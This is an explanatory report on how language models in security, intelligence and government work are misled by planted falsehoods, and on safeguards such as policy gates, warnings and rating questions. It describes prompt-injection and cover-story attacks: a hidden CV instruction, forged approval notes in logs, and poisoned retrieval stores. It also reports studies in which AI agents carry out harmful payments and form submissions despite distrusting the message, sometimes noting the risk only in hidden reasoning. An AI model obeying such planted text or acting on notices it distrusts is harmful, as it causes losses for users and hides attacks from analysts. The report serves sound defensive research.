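# How language models can be misled by false information in government and cybersecurity use, and what protects them

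## What it means for a language model to be misled, and where it matters

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Security teams, intelligence services and public agencies use such models to sort and summarise material that their staff have no time to read, including some written by people with a reason to deceive.

Suppose a company's security software notices an unfamiliar program running on a server and sends an alert to a language model for triage, the job of deciding which alerts to close and which to send to a human analyst. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a basic design in which the model receives the alert, up to 25 of the recorded events behind it, and some background on the people and machines involved. The model returns a verdict, a confidence and a list of the events it relied on. A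 verdict of "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. If an intruder started the program and worded its command line to mention approved maintenance, the log would record that wording accurately, with no tampering, but the claim about maintenance would be false. If the model accepted the claim and closed the alert, no analyst would see it.

A cover story is a plausible false explanation that an attacker puts in a field they control. It exploits a model's misinformation susceptibility, or credulity, which is its tendency to accept, repeat or act on false statements it is given. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, regardless of intent. A planted falsehood is the narrower case in which an adversary puts the statement where a model will read it. The survey, which covers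 research up to June 2026, found far more work on models that write or detect misinformation than on models that are misled by it, though research on the second group has grown recently.

### What a model reads

A model answers using what it learned in training, which is stored in its internal numbers, and its input, also called the context. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), a paper on models that grade answers, describes the context as a mixture of user instructions, retrieved documents and tool outputs. When the two sources disagree, the model has to resolve the conflict, usually without an explicit rule.

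The input is a single run of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. It typically starts with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the job, and continues with the user's question and anything the surrounding software adds. In an example from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), a user asks a financial assistant about a company's operating cash flow. Before the model answers, the software searches a store of documents, finds two about the company's results and pastes them into the input. This step, called retrieval, lets a model answer questions that its training never covered, but it also lets anyone who can write to the document store write to the model's input. Adding false documents to such a store is called corpus poisoning.

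Tool use lets a model's output trigger actions. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop, carrying out any function call in the model's output and feeding the result back as input. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models with simulated tools that could submit web forms, make payments, send messages and update calendars. If a model with no tools accepts a false payment notice, it gives a wrong answer that somebody may still catch, but a model with a payment tool can send the money. Because tool results become input, a false web page or message fetched at one step can also affect what the model does next.

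### Errors that resemble credulity

Being misled is most often confused with hallucination, in which the model makes up the falsehood itself. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and distinguishes it from factual error. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the source. By the same definition, a model that answers "Mars" is not hallucinating.

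So reducing hallucination does not necessarily make a model harder to mislead, and may make it easier if the method ties answers more closely to the supplied documents. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, uses "misinformation" for false statements that a model produces, whereas this report uses it for false statements that a model is given. The first remedy in the entry is retrieval from trusted databases, which is sound advice as long as the databases are trustworthy, but an adversary may poison them.

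Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from false information, because both can reach a model by the same routes. It is text in a model's input that is meant to give the model instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no direct access to the system and relies on it to pick up the text. It can work because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

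The candidate could instead replace the hidden order in the CV with a claim to a degree that no university awarded. The model is supposed to read that claim, since its task is to judge qualifications. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data, which would stop the hidden order, would therefore let the false degree through. Canale likewise concluded from security logs that telling a model to treat every field as data "does not stop content that is data". In those logs, commands aimed at the model rarely worked, but cover stories often did.

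Official categories do not separate planted falsehoods from injected instructions. NIST classes the poisoning of a retrieval collection as indirect prompt injection, because in both cases the attacker controls material that the model takes in at run time. That grouping helps in tracing how hostile text got in, but it is less useful for choosing a safeguard, because a filter that looks for commands will not detect a false statement of fact. Real attacks also combine the two. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested log entries containing a forged note in which a supposed supervisor states that the activity is approved and tells the model to mark it harmless. The claim of approval is a planted falsehood and the order is an injection, so a defence against one may not stop the other.

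A misled model is also different from one that deceives. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as output that misrepresents information known to the system, with intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. A model that repeats an error from a Wikipedia article does not meet that definition, and neither does the triage model in the opening case, which does not withhold anything it has worked out about the intruder. *AI Deception* (2025) likewise distinguishes deception from hallucination by whether the behaviour is strategic. An analyst reading a false summary cannot tell from the summary alone which of these failures produced it.

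### From entry to reliance

A planted falsehood has to pass several points before it does harm, and each of them is a place to stop it.

False information can reach a model through its training data, through retrieval, or in the evidence the model has to judge. Developers collect training text from the web on a vast scale, and NIST notes that attackers may be able to buy some of the domains on a published list of training sources and replace their content. Planting false information in the evidence is the easiest route. The attacker in Pandey and Bhujang's study has no password and no access to the internal network, but can send a request to a public server, which logs the request, including the parts the sender made up.

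The model then "weighs" the statement against everything else it has, which is shorthand for a computation that nobody observes directly. Researchers can ask the model for a rating, and Kanaan and colleagues, who use a seven-point credibility scale, treat the answer as an expressed judgement and not as an inner belief. Discrimination, which is how well such ratings separate true items from false ones, is easily confused with response bias, which is a general leaning towards belief or disbelief, whatever the item. If a model lowers every rating by two points, its response bias shifts towards disbelief, but it gets no better at telling a real notice from a forged one.

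The model then answers or acts. Models sometimes carry out a request from a message they have just rated untrustworthy, a mismatch known as the belief–action gap.

Finally, a person or program relies on the model's output. OWASP uses the term overreliance for users who trust that output too much to check it. In an automated pipeline, the software may close an alert without any user checking it. Pandey and Bhujang point out that even a model with no power to act can do damage, since a summary that leaves out an attack can delay the response to it. But one attack often sets off several alerts, so analysts may still notice it after one alert is wrongly closed. Canale therefore counts wrongly closed alerts separately from lost attacks, which have no alerts left in the analysts' queue. Canale's recommended design also includes a policy gate, a fixed rule outside the model that limits what the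 model may decide. The gate sends alerts above a set level of risk straight to an analyst and never to the model, so text in a log field cannot cause the model to close them.

### Three settings

**Security operations.** A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. In Canale's simulated company, about 422,500 recorded events a day produce 4,732 warning signals, which software combines into 85 alerts for the model. Such centres also use threat intelligence, the reports and data feeds about attackers, their methods and their traces. Much of it comes from social networks, forums and blogs. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) explains that defenders don't rely only on trusted sources because lists of them go out of date and informal sources can be early. It cites a study that found Twitter posts relevant to a software flaw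 up to 148 days before the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed it.

**Intelligence triage.** Intelligence services have to decide which incoming reports deserve an analyst's time, and some, including the CIA, now use language models in their work. Their opponents have long fed them false reports. The US National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes a "deception circle", a scheme attributed to the CIA officer J.J. Angleton. An enemy agent posing as an informant supplies false material, and a second agent inside the service reports how its officers receive it, so that the enemy can adjust the next report. If outsiders can see how a model responds, the enemy may not need the second agent. Canale's tests simulate what security researchers call an adaptive attacker, which learns only whether the model closed the alert, then rewrites the cover story and tries again.

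**Public administration.** Agencies read job applications, benefit claims, tip-offs and comments on proposed rules. Members of the public write most of these, and many stand to gain from a particular decision, so their falsehoods are likely to be smaller and more numerous than those of a hostile state. The example of doctored CVs described above applies here unchanged. Staff who let an assistant handle their mail also face false administrative notices. Of the 196 notices that Kanaan and colleagues wrote for their tests, 117 concern schedules, locations or procedures and look nothing like familiar scams.

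These settings are difficult for three reasons. First, the author of a text may profit from its being believed and can adapt false claims to the reader, unlike ordinary errors in an encyclopedia article. Second, the statements tend to concern new or local matters that the model can't check from memory, such as whether someone serviced a particular server last night or whether a new informant is honest. Kanaan and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues (2025), who found models more susceptible to misinformation about events after their training ended. Third, there is too much text for people to read, and having a person verify everything would remove most of the reason for using a model, along with most of the danger. Canale argues that analysts' attention limits a large security team more than computing power does, and judges every design by the share of attacks it finds while raising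 at most ten false alarms a day.

### What the adversary wants

The National Research Council report summarises work by Whaley, who drew on examples from war and conjuring and concluded in 1982 that every deception both hides what is real and shows what is false. In the opening case, the intruder does both by making a hostile program look like a maintenance job. Adversaries differ in which of the two they care about.

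Pandey and Bhujang list the results that would help an intruder hide a real event: a harmless label on a hostile event, a summary that omits or plays down the attack, or advice to take no action. Other adversaries want defenders to believe in an event that never happened. Shafee and colleagues describe forum users who announced major data breaches based on invented or recycled data. News media and threat intelligence feeds passed on some of these claims before anyone had verified them, and defenders spent effort on the wrong problem.

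An adversary may also only want to waste the defenders' time, in which case it hardly matters whether anyone believes a given item for long. *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers junk input that multiplies detections until analysts waste hours correcting them, and floods of minor events that an agent must each send for human review. A related MITRE entry, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, describes attacks that reduce confidence in a system until the organisation spends money trying to repair it and goes back to doing the work by hand.

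Guarding against one of these aims leaves a defender more exposed to the other. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a 2019 US Army manual distinguishes deception that reduces the target's uncertainty from deception that increases it. The first kind leaves the target "especially certain and very wrong" and works best on strong-minded commanders who accept risk. The second works better on hesitant commanders, who delay a decision until it is too late. Similarly, a triage model that closes alerts readily is vulnerable to a cover story, while one that passes every doubtful item to an analyst is vulnerable to a flood of such items. Shifting the model's response bias reduces one vulnerability but increases the other, so protecting against both requires controls outside the model or a model that is better at telling real threats from harmless activity.

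## How a model weighs a false statement against what it knows

A language model that correctly names Delaware as the first US state may switch to Virginia after reading a paragraph that argues for Virginia. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between a model's training and its input a knowledge conflict. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, used the Virginia paragraph and more than a thousand similar ones to count how often models abandon correct answers. In such experiments, a model "knows" a fact if it gives the right answer with no document in its input.

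A model should judge how far a given statement ought to change its answer, rather than always trusting either its training or its input. Retrieval exists because training goes out of date, so a model that always relied on its training would ignore a genuine report of a new software flaw. But if it always trusted its input, it would repeat whatever an adversary wrote.

### The ideal: Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, answers that question. In odds form it reads:

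posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, before any report arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forum user announces a data breach at a company, and only one such claim in twenty turns out to be true. The prior odds are 1 to 19. If a post like this is four times as likely to appear after a real breach as without one, the odds rise to 4 to 19, or a probability of 4/23 (about 17%). If two more people report the breach, each from their own evidence, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds are then 64 to 19, or a probability of about 77%.

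Now suppose the two later posts are copies of the first. Once the first post exists, people will copy it whether or not the breach happened, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 17%. A reader who mistakes copies for independent reports will multiply the odds by four for each post. Six identical posts would then give odds of 4,096 to 19, or a probability of more than 99%. An attacker can therefore mislead such a reader by reposting a single false report.

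The likelihood ratio also depends on who can produce the report. A notice under a ministry's heading is strong evidence if only the ministry can issue one. If anybody can type the heading, forgers will put it on false claims too, and the ratio falls towards 1.

Nobody programs a language model to do this calculation, but the rule is a useful standard for judging one. The prior odds in favor of a well-known fact should be so high that one anonymous paragraph contradicting it hardly changes them.

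### Known facts

A single false paragraph often sways models a great deal. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 431,113 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a model write false passages for them. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V2.5. When a model had answered a question correctly unaided, they added one false passage and asked again. The models relied on their own knowledge over the passage less than 20% of the time. They did much better when a true passage accompanied the false one. They generally favored the true passage, and the larger models favored it more strongly.

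Models seem credulous partly because they follow instructions. Han and colleagues told models to choose an answer "based on the document", and a model that does so will give the document's answer even when it is false. When GPT-4o received the question and the false document together, it adopted the false answer on 47% to 72% of the questions whose answers it knew, depending on the question set. Han and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model to use its own knowledge if the document appeared to contain incorrect information. Adding such a warning takes little effort, but its effect depends heavily on the model. On one question set, it reduced GPT-4o's rate by 69% relative to the rate without the warning, and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 20%. It made almost no difference to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training).

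Han and colleagues tested how instruction tuning affects a model's tendency to accept a false document over what it knows. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then use instruction tuning to teach it to follow requests. A tuned model's input labels each passage as the user's turn or the assistant's, meaning the model's own earlier output. The experiment put the same false document under each label, before and after tuning. The questions were drawn from Google searches. In Llama-3-8B, tuning raised the share of questions the model knew the answer to but got wrong after reading a document in the user's turn from 52% to 77%. For a document in the assistant's turn, the share fell from 66% to 47%. In the other three open models, the share rose for both labels, but more for the user's turn. Before tuning, a document in the assistant's turn misled all four models more often than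 one in the user's turn. After tuning, the user's turn had the stronger effect in every model except Qwen2.5-7B. On these questions, tuning made most of the models easier to mislead overall and gave the user's turn more influence relative to the assistant's, which is a problem if the surrounding software pastes retrieved documents into the user's turn.

### False premises and recent events

People often ask questions that assume a false claim is true. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) collected such questions, based on 216 false claims, from chatbot logs and social media, and generated more from the same claims. One question was how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid its radiation. Another model graded the answers of 15 models from 1 (reinforces the falsehood) to 5 (fully corrects it). Its grades agreed closely with those of two human raters on a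 sample of 70.

Llama-3.1-70B reinforced the false premise in 57% of its answers, GPT-4 in 37% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 26%. All the models did far better when the user asked directly whether the claim was true. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, judged 82% of claims correctly in a multiple-choice test, so it had most of the knowledge it needed but often failed to apply it.

Other work has found the same gap. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models do not reliably resist requests for false medical content, even when they can identify the request as flawed. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models explicitly told to correct false information in a problem did so less than half the time, despite having the right knowledge. Their accuracy fell by 10% to 72%, compared with 4% to 20% for models that reason at length before answering. *MultiHoax* (2025)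 reports that recent models easily handle the simple false premises that defeated earlier ones, but struggle with false premises that take several steps of reasoning to detect.

What a model learned in training does not help it judge claims about later events. On false claims that first appeared in 2025, which were mostly too recent for the models' training data, most models reinforced the falsehood in more than 70% of answers and few suggested checking it. Guo and colleagues compared these with a separate set of older claims, so some of the gap in results may come from differences between the claims themselves. But they also found, in three open models, that the less certain a model was about a claim, the worse it handled questions that assumed the claim was true (correlations of about −0.5). Under Bayes' rule, an uninformed reader should move some way towards the claim and stay in doubt,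 but the models tended to go along with it completely. This is a problem for alert triage and intelligence work, which deal mostly with new or local matters.

### Format and named source

A model that has no memory to check a statement against can judge it only by the text, including its style and stated origin. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how much these matter in a study of 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Physicians also picked 140 false health claims from public forums. The prompt asked the model to identify any incorrect or fabricated information.

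Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of the falsehoods in clinical notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the notes and the posts contained different falsehoods. Training data probably include rebuttals of common forum rumours, but hardly anyone has had reason to rebut the advice about milk. The tests that kept the same claim and reworded the prompt around it avoid this problem. Adding that a senior clinician endorsed the claim raised acceptance overall and in the clinical notes, but made no real difference to the forum claims. Adding that many people believed it cut acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth, perhaps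 because the phrase resembles a textbook fallacy.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) varied the named source more systematically. The researchers took 10,932 medical exam and case questions and added a false claim to each, supporting one wrong answer. They randomly presented the claim as an official document such as a guideline, as a bare statement or as a patient's belief. When a model had first answered correctly, the official version led it to a wrong answer 69.5% of the time, the bare statement 65.2% and the patient's belief 18.5%.

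False claims with no stated author succeeded almost as often as those attributed to a guideline, but claims attributed to a layperson, in this case a patient, succeeded much less often. Part of that drop may come from more tentative wording, but an attacker has no reason to pose as a layperson or sound tentative. The content of the claim also mattered. Invented exceptions to a rule succeeded 64% of the time and altered thresholds 61%, compared with 21% for irrelevant but eye-catching details. The cover story in the opening example, "approved maintenance", is an invented exception.

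Style has a smaller and less consistent effect. Peng and colleagues rewrote the same falsehoods in six styles and found that encyclopedic and scientific prose misled models most on simple factual questions. News reports and confident assertions misled them more on questions that took several steps to answer.

### How far current models differ

The newest models in these studies date from early 2026. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that each one lost in Zhou and colleagues' tests after reading a single false claim, when set to reason less or more before answering.

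| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Medical knowledge does not predict resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of all on the original questions, at 83.5%, and GPT-5.4 was only two points behind but lost far fewer of its answers. Extra reasoning helped the GPT and Claude models slightly and made both Gemini models worse. When the input included a true statement for the right answer along with false ones for all the others, the stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their correct answers, while some open-weight and medical models lost up to 52%. (Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.)

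Older models vary even more. In Omar and colleagues' study, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the falsehoods and Gemma-3-4b accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, while those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers to keep data in-house may therefore be using one that is more likely to accept false statements.

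Zhou and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Warning the models that the added context might be false lowered the loss rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in three models. On a set of very hard questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources cut its loss rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, although Flash-Lite with the same tools still lost 40.7%. Search takes extra time and computing, and it only helps when the relevant information is online, which is not the case for most local matters, such as last night's server maintenance.

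### Repetition

Sometimes two documents disagree about a matter the model knows nothing about. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) isolates this case by using only invented people, companies, newspapers and government agencies. The study gave thirteen open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Each model answered with and without named sources, and the study measured the effect of the source by the change in the probability of each answer.

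The models largely agreed in ranking government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Within a type, they favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When asked directly which source was more credible, the models usually gave the same order, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they reversed a preference they had shown in their other answers. Source credibility scores based on such ratings may therefore not match how a model weighs sources when it answers questions.

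Repetition can reverse a model's preference between sources. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models a table from a government agency and a conflicting table from a social media user. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 switched to favouring it, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the two copies were credited to different users. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table.

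This is close to the opposite of what Bayes' rule prescribes. A claim should become more credible when a second independent source supports it, not when the same source is repeated, yet the models responded mainly to repetition. An adversary who can't forge a government source may be able to outweigh one by posting the same claim twice. Length doesn't have the same effect. When Han and colleagues added paragraphs of new argument to their false documents, acceptance did not consistently rise.

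The models in the experiment had to choose an answer without step-by-step reasoning, and none were leading commercial systems, which may handle repetition better. Telling the models not to be influenced by repetition weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. After Schuster and colleagues trained the small Gemma-3-4B to answer the same way with or without duplicates, and added a prompt to consider the sources, the shift fell from 33 points to 7. Deleting duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler, but they caution that real collections are hard to deduplicate and that doing so without regard to source would be a mistake. When two agencies reach the same finding separately, their reports corroborate each other, and a crude filter would delete one of them.

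### Suspicion and discrimination

Most of the figures so far measure only how often a model accepts falsehoods, so they mix its ability to tell true statements from false ones (discrimination) with its general tendency to accept or reject statements (response bias). Psychologists who study detection tasks measure the two separately.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of true items accepted against the share of false items accepted at every cut-off on the rating scale. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

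Response bias is measured at one particular cut-off by the criterion, c:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true items accepted, F is the share of false items accepted, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, e.g. z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.75) = 0.67. The value of c is negative when responses lean towards belief and positive when they lean towards disbelief.

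Suppose a model rates four real and four forged notices on a seven-point scale, and the software accepts any notice rated 5 or above. Then someone adds a warning about forgeries to the prompt, and every rating drops by one point.

| | Ratings of real notices | Ratings of forged notices | Real accepted | Forged accepted | AUC | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.72 | −0.34 |
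| After the warning | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.72 | +0.34 |

With the warning, the model rejects one more forgery and one more real notice, so it still gets five of the eight right. It ranks the eight notices in the same order as before, so the AUC is unchanged. In a test that used only forgeries, the warning would appear to have halved the model's susceptibility. The change may be worthwhile if forgeries do more harm than delays, but moving the cut-off from 5 to 6 would have had the same effect without any warning.

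Several of the studies above are open to this objection. Peng and colleagues asked models whether a passage was misinformation but showed them only false passages, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. On simple factual falsehoods about things the models knew, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 73%, the 7-billion version 14% and the 72-billion version 57%. Because the scores did not rise steadily with model size, they seem to reflect differences in readiness to say yes more than differences in skill. MediPhi, a medical model in Omar and colleagues' study, accepted none of the falsehoods, but Dennstädt notes that this was only because it refused to answer almost anything. *MisinfoBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the limits of single scores by measuring resilience to misinformation along several dimensions.

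Guo and colleagues included a control that is usually missing, a set of matching questions with true premises. Without it, a method that denied every premise would look like a success. One of their safeguards had the model check each question for misinformation first and, if it found any, answer under a warning. The other gave the model a summary of web search results. The check improved GPT-4's handling of false premises by 13.4% and the search summary by 15.7%, and neither caused much needless disagreement with true premises across the models tested. The safeguards therefore helped models distinguish false premises from true ones, not just reject more premises. Even so, more than half of the answers to false-premise questions still received one of the two lowest grades.

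## When a model acts on a message it distrusts

A model that rates a forged payment notice 2 out of 7 for credibility and then pays it does as much damage as one that believed it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan and colleagues, October 2026) measures this belief–action gap by asking models to rate each message, then giving them the means to act on it.

### Generated and archived falsehoods

The study also measured ratings alone. Four models, instructed to mislead, wrote 10,794 passages about events too recent to be in the tested models' training data. GPT-4o-mini then picked out the 8,201 that seemed credible and likely to spread. Three models rated a sample of these alongside genuine information from public agencies, and the genuine items scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Two of the three also rated an archive of fact-checked false claims and credible news, and the credible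 news scored more than 2 points higher.

The result shows that models rate these two collections differently, but it does not show that AI-written falsehoods are more convincing or harder for models to spot. Two annotators checked 150 of the selected passages and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false, so there was very little falsehood to detect. The archived claims may also have been easier to judge because they, or similar claims, were in the models' training data.

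The passages also could not be used to test actions, because none of them told the reader to do anything concrete. Kanaan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini write a separate set of notices that gave concrete instructions.

### Five models and 196 false notices

Each of the 196 notices makes a false claim in the name of a fictional organisation and asks the reader to act on it. Seventy-nine ask for login details or a payment and resemble familiar scams. The other 117 are the logistics notices mentioned earlier, about schedules, locations and procedures. Every false notice has a genuine counterpart from the same organisation. In one pair, the false notice says that a university has closed and that students must reapply for financial aid that day, while the genuine one says that registration for a volunteer fair is open.

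In each trial, the model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked for a specific action in the same conversation, such as submitting a form at a given address with a given student number. The model could use any of its four simulated tools. Software counted an action as harmful if the tool call was complete and contained the details that would cause the loss. Human annotators reviewed 60 of these verdicts and agreed with 56.

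The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action. "Distrusted" notices are those the model had rated 3 or lower.

| Model | Distrusted notices | Logistics notices | Login and payment notices | All notices | All notices, no rating question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 93% | 48% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 95% | 65% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
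| Gemma-2-27B | 67% | 98% | 34% | 72% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 27% | 48% | 0% | 29% | 48% |

Four of the five are small open-weight models, and the only commercial one, Gemini-3.6-Flash, did much better than the rest. It refused every login and payment notice but acted on nearly half of the logistics notices, despite rating them 1.7 on average. In the four open models, ratings of logistics notices were not significantly related to what the models did. Kanaan and colleagues infer that the recognisable risk of an action, such as sending money, does more to stop a model from acting than its low rating of the message does.

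Acting on a logistics notice is not always a clear mistake. Most users who ask an assistant to put a new meeting place in the calendar would want the entry made if nothing available to the assistant contradicts it. The scoring also did not distinguish a model that acted silently from one that acted and warned the user. Still, these cases are harder to excuse because the model had already rated the message as doubtful before acting on it.

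The models behaved much the same with 204 real attacks, which the study adapted from fact-checking archives (104) and a collection of fraudulent text messages (100). The open models acted on 65% to 99% of the attacks they distrusted. Gemini acted on 45% of the fact-checked claims but only 5% of the text messages, which again fits its resistance to familiar scams.

### What the rating question changes

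Asking the model for a rating was itself a safeguard. Without the question, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, with rises of 27 points for login and payment notices and 7 points for logistics notices. An assistant in ordinary use does not rate each message, so the last column of the table is probably closer to what an organisation would see.

The question may also be a safeguard with few drawbacks. It adds one short exchange per message. In the study's later training experiment, untrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B completed 97.5% of genuine requests with or without the question. On the real attacks, the question lowered harmful actions from 92% to 78% in Llama and from 94% to 87% in Gemma. It is unclear whether it would also leave genuine requests unaffected in Gemini, which tends to refuse more.

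### The user's request

In all these trials the user explicitly asked for the harmful action, so the models may just have been obeying. To test this, Kanaan and colleagues changed the request so that the user forwarded the message, listed any details a tool might need, and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best. Across 391 generated and real attacks, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. When the models distrusted the message, the rate of harmful actions fell from 67% to 27%. Gemini's rate across all messages, trusted or not, fell from 28% to 1%.

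The researchers had decided in advance that obedience could not be the whole explanation if at least half of the harmful actions remained, and the result barely met that threshold. Completion of genuine tasks fell by a similar proportion, so the models had mostly become less likely to act at all. Adding a sentence that allowed the model to decline cut harmful actions by 33 points, but it also cut genuine ones.

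Making the messages look more suspicious had far less effect. GPT-4o rewrote 395 of them with spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent capitals while keeping the claims and the requested action. Average ratings dropped by almost a point, but the rate of harmful actions dropped by only 4.8 percentage points. When a model rated a rewritten message 1 or 2, it still acted 65% of the time.

How agency staff phrase their requests therefore matters. An assistant told to "deal with this email" has some room to refuse, but one told to "pay the fee in this email" has very little, and a hurried employee who has already been fooled will give the second kind of instruction.

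### Newer models on scam websites

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites on their own computers and gave each model an ordinary task there, such as booking a rental or buying a course. Every site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. One site's terms, for example, stated that a deposit to a private owner would not count towards the rent.

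The models completed the fraudulent transaction in between 11% of cases (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). In 45% of those failures, the model had mentioned a specific risk on the site before going ahead. When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly whether each site was a scam, they correctly identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those where they had completed the transaction. The direct question could have prompted a closer look, so this doesn't prove that the models had recognised the fraud the first time.

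Most of the models that voiced a concern and went ahead anyway cited the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any unexpected fee below it. The models went through with 28% of scams that required a payment, but only 2% of those that required login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Gemini-3.6-Flash's perfect record on the login and payment notices may therefore reflect how closely those notices resembled scams more than how the model handles payments in general. The websites that fooled the most models looked like ordinary shops and services and required an ordinary payment.

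A security team that monitors only what an agent writes to its users would miss many of these cases. In 164 of the 220 failures where the model noted a risk, it did so only in its reasoning, not in any response.

### Warnings, examples and reminders

Kanaan and colleagues tested several messages that an organisation could add to a prompt without retraining the model. The simplest was a 44-word warning that fraudsters often use notices about urgent deadlines, account checks and fees, with advice to verify any such claim through an official channel before acting. They compared it with "prebunks" of about 200 words, which contained a warning, an example of a misleading message and a rebuttal. Another version reminded the model of the rating it had just given. The control was an unrelated message about as long as the prebunks.

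Compared with that control, the warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four models and had no significant effect on Qwen3-14B. The prebunks were never more effective than the warning, even when their examples had the same form as the attacks. The reminder reduced harmful actions by 16 points on average, about as much as the warning did. It was the most effective message for Gemma-2-9B, lowering its rate of harmful actions from 83% to 56%, compared with 79% for the warning.

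The warning and both prebunks improved discrimination in all five models, but Qwen3-14B still acted on almost everything. A test that measured only ratings would have recorded a success for that model.

An earlier, smaller experiment by the same team had suggested that a good worked example could help. On 20 notices written by the researchers, Gemma-2-27B carried out the harmful action in 77% of trials with no message, 44% with a warning and 23% with a warning plus one short worked example. Its performance on genuine tasks barely fell. But adding the example gave Gemma-2-9B no advantage over the warning alone. Llama-3.1-8B carried out the harmful action less often with the warning alone (20% of trials) than with the example added (32%), but the warning alone also cut its performance on genuine tasks from 79% to 44%. A safeguard that suits one model can fail in another from the same family,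 so an organisation would need to test it on the model it uses, and again after an upgrade.

### What a warning costs when most notices are genuine

The warning reduced Gemini-3.6-Flash's rate of harmful actions from 29% to 7%, the lowest in the main test. It also reduced the model's completion of genuine tasks from 89% to 48%. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on how many incoming notices are false.

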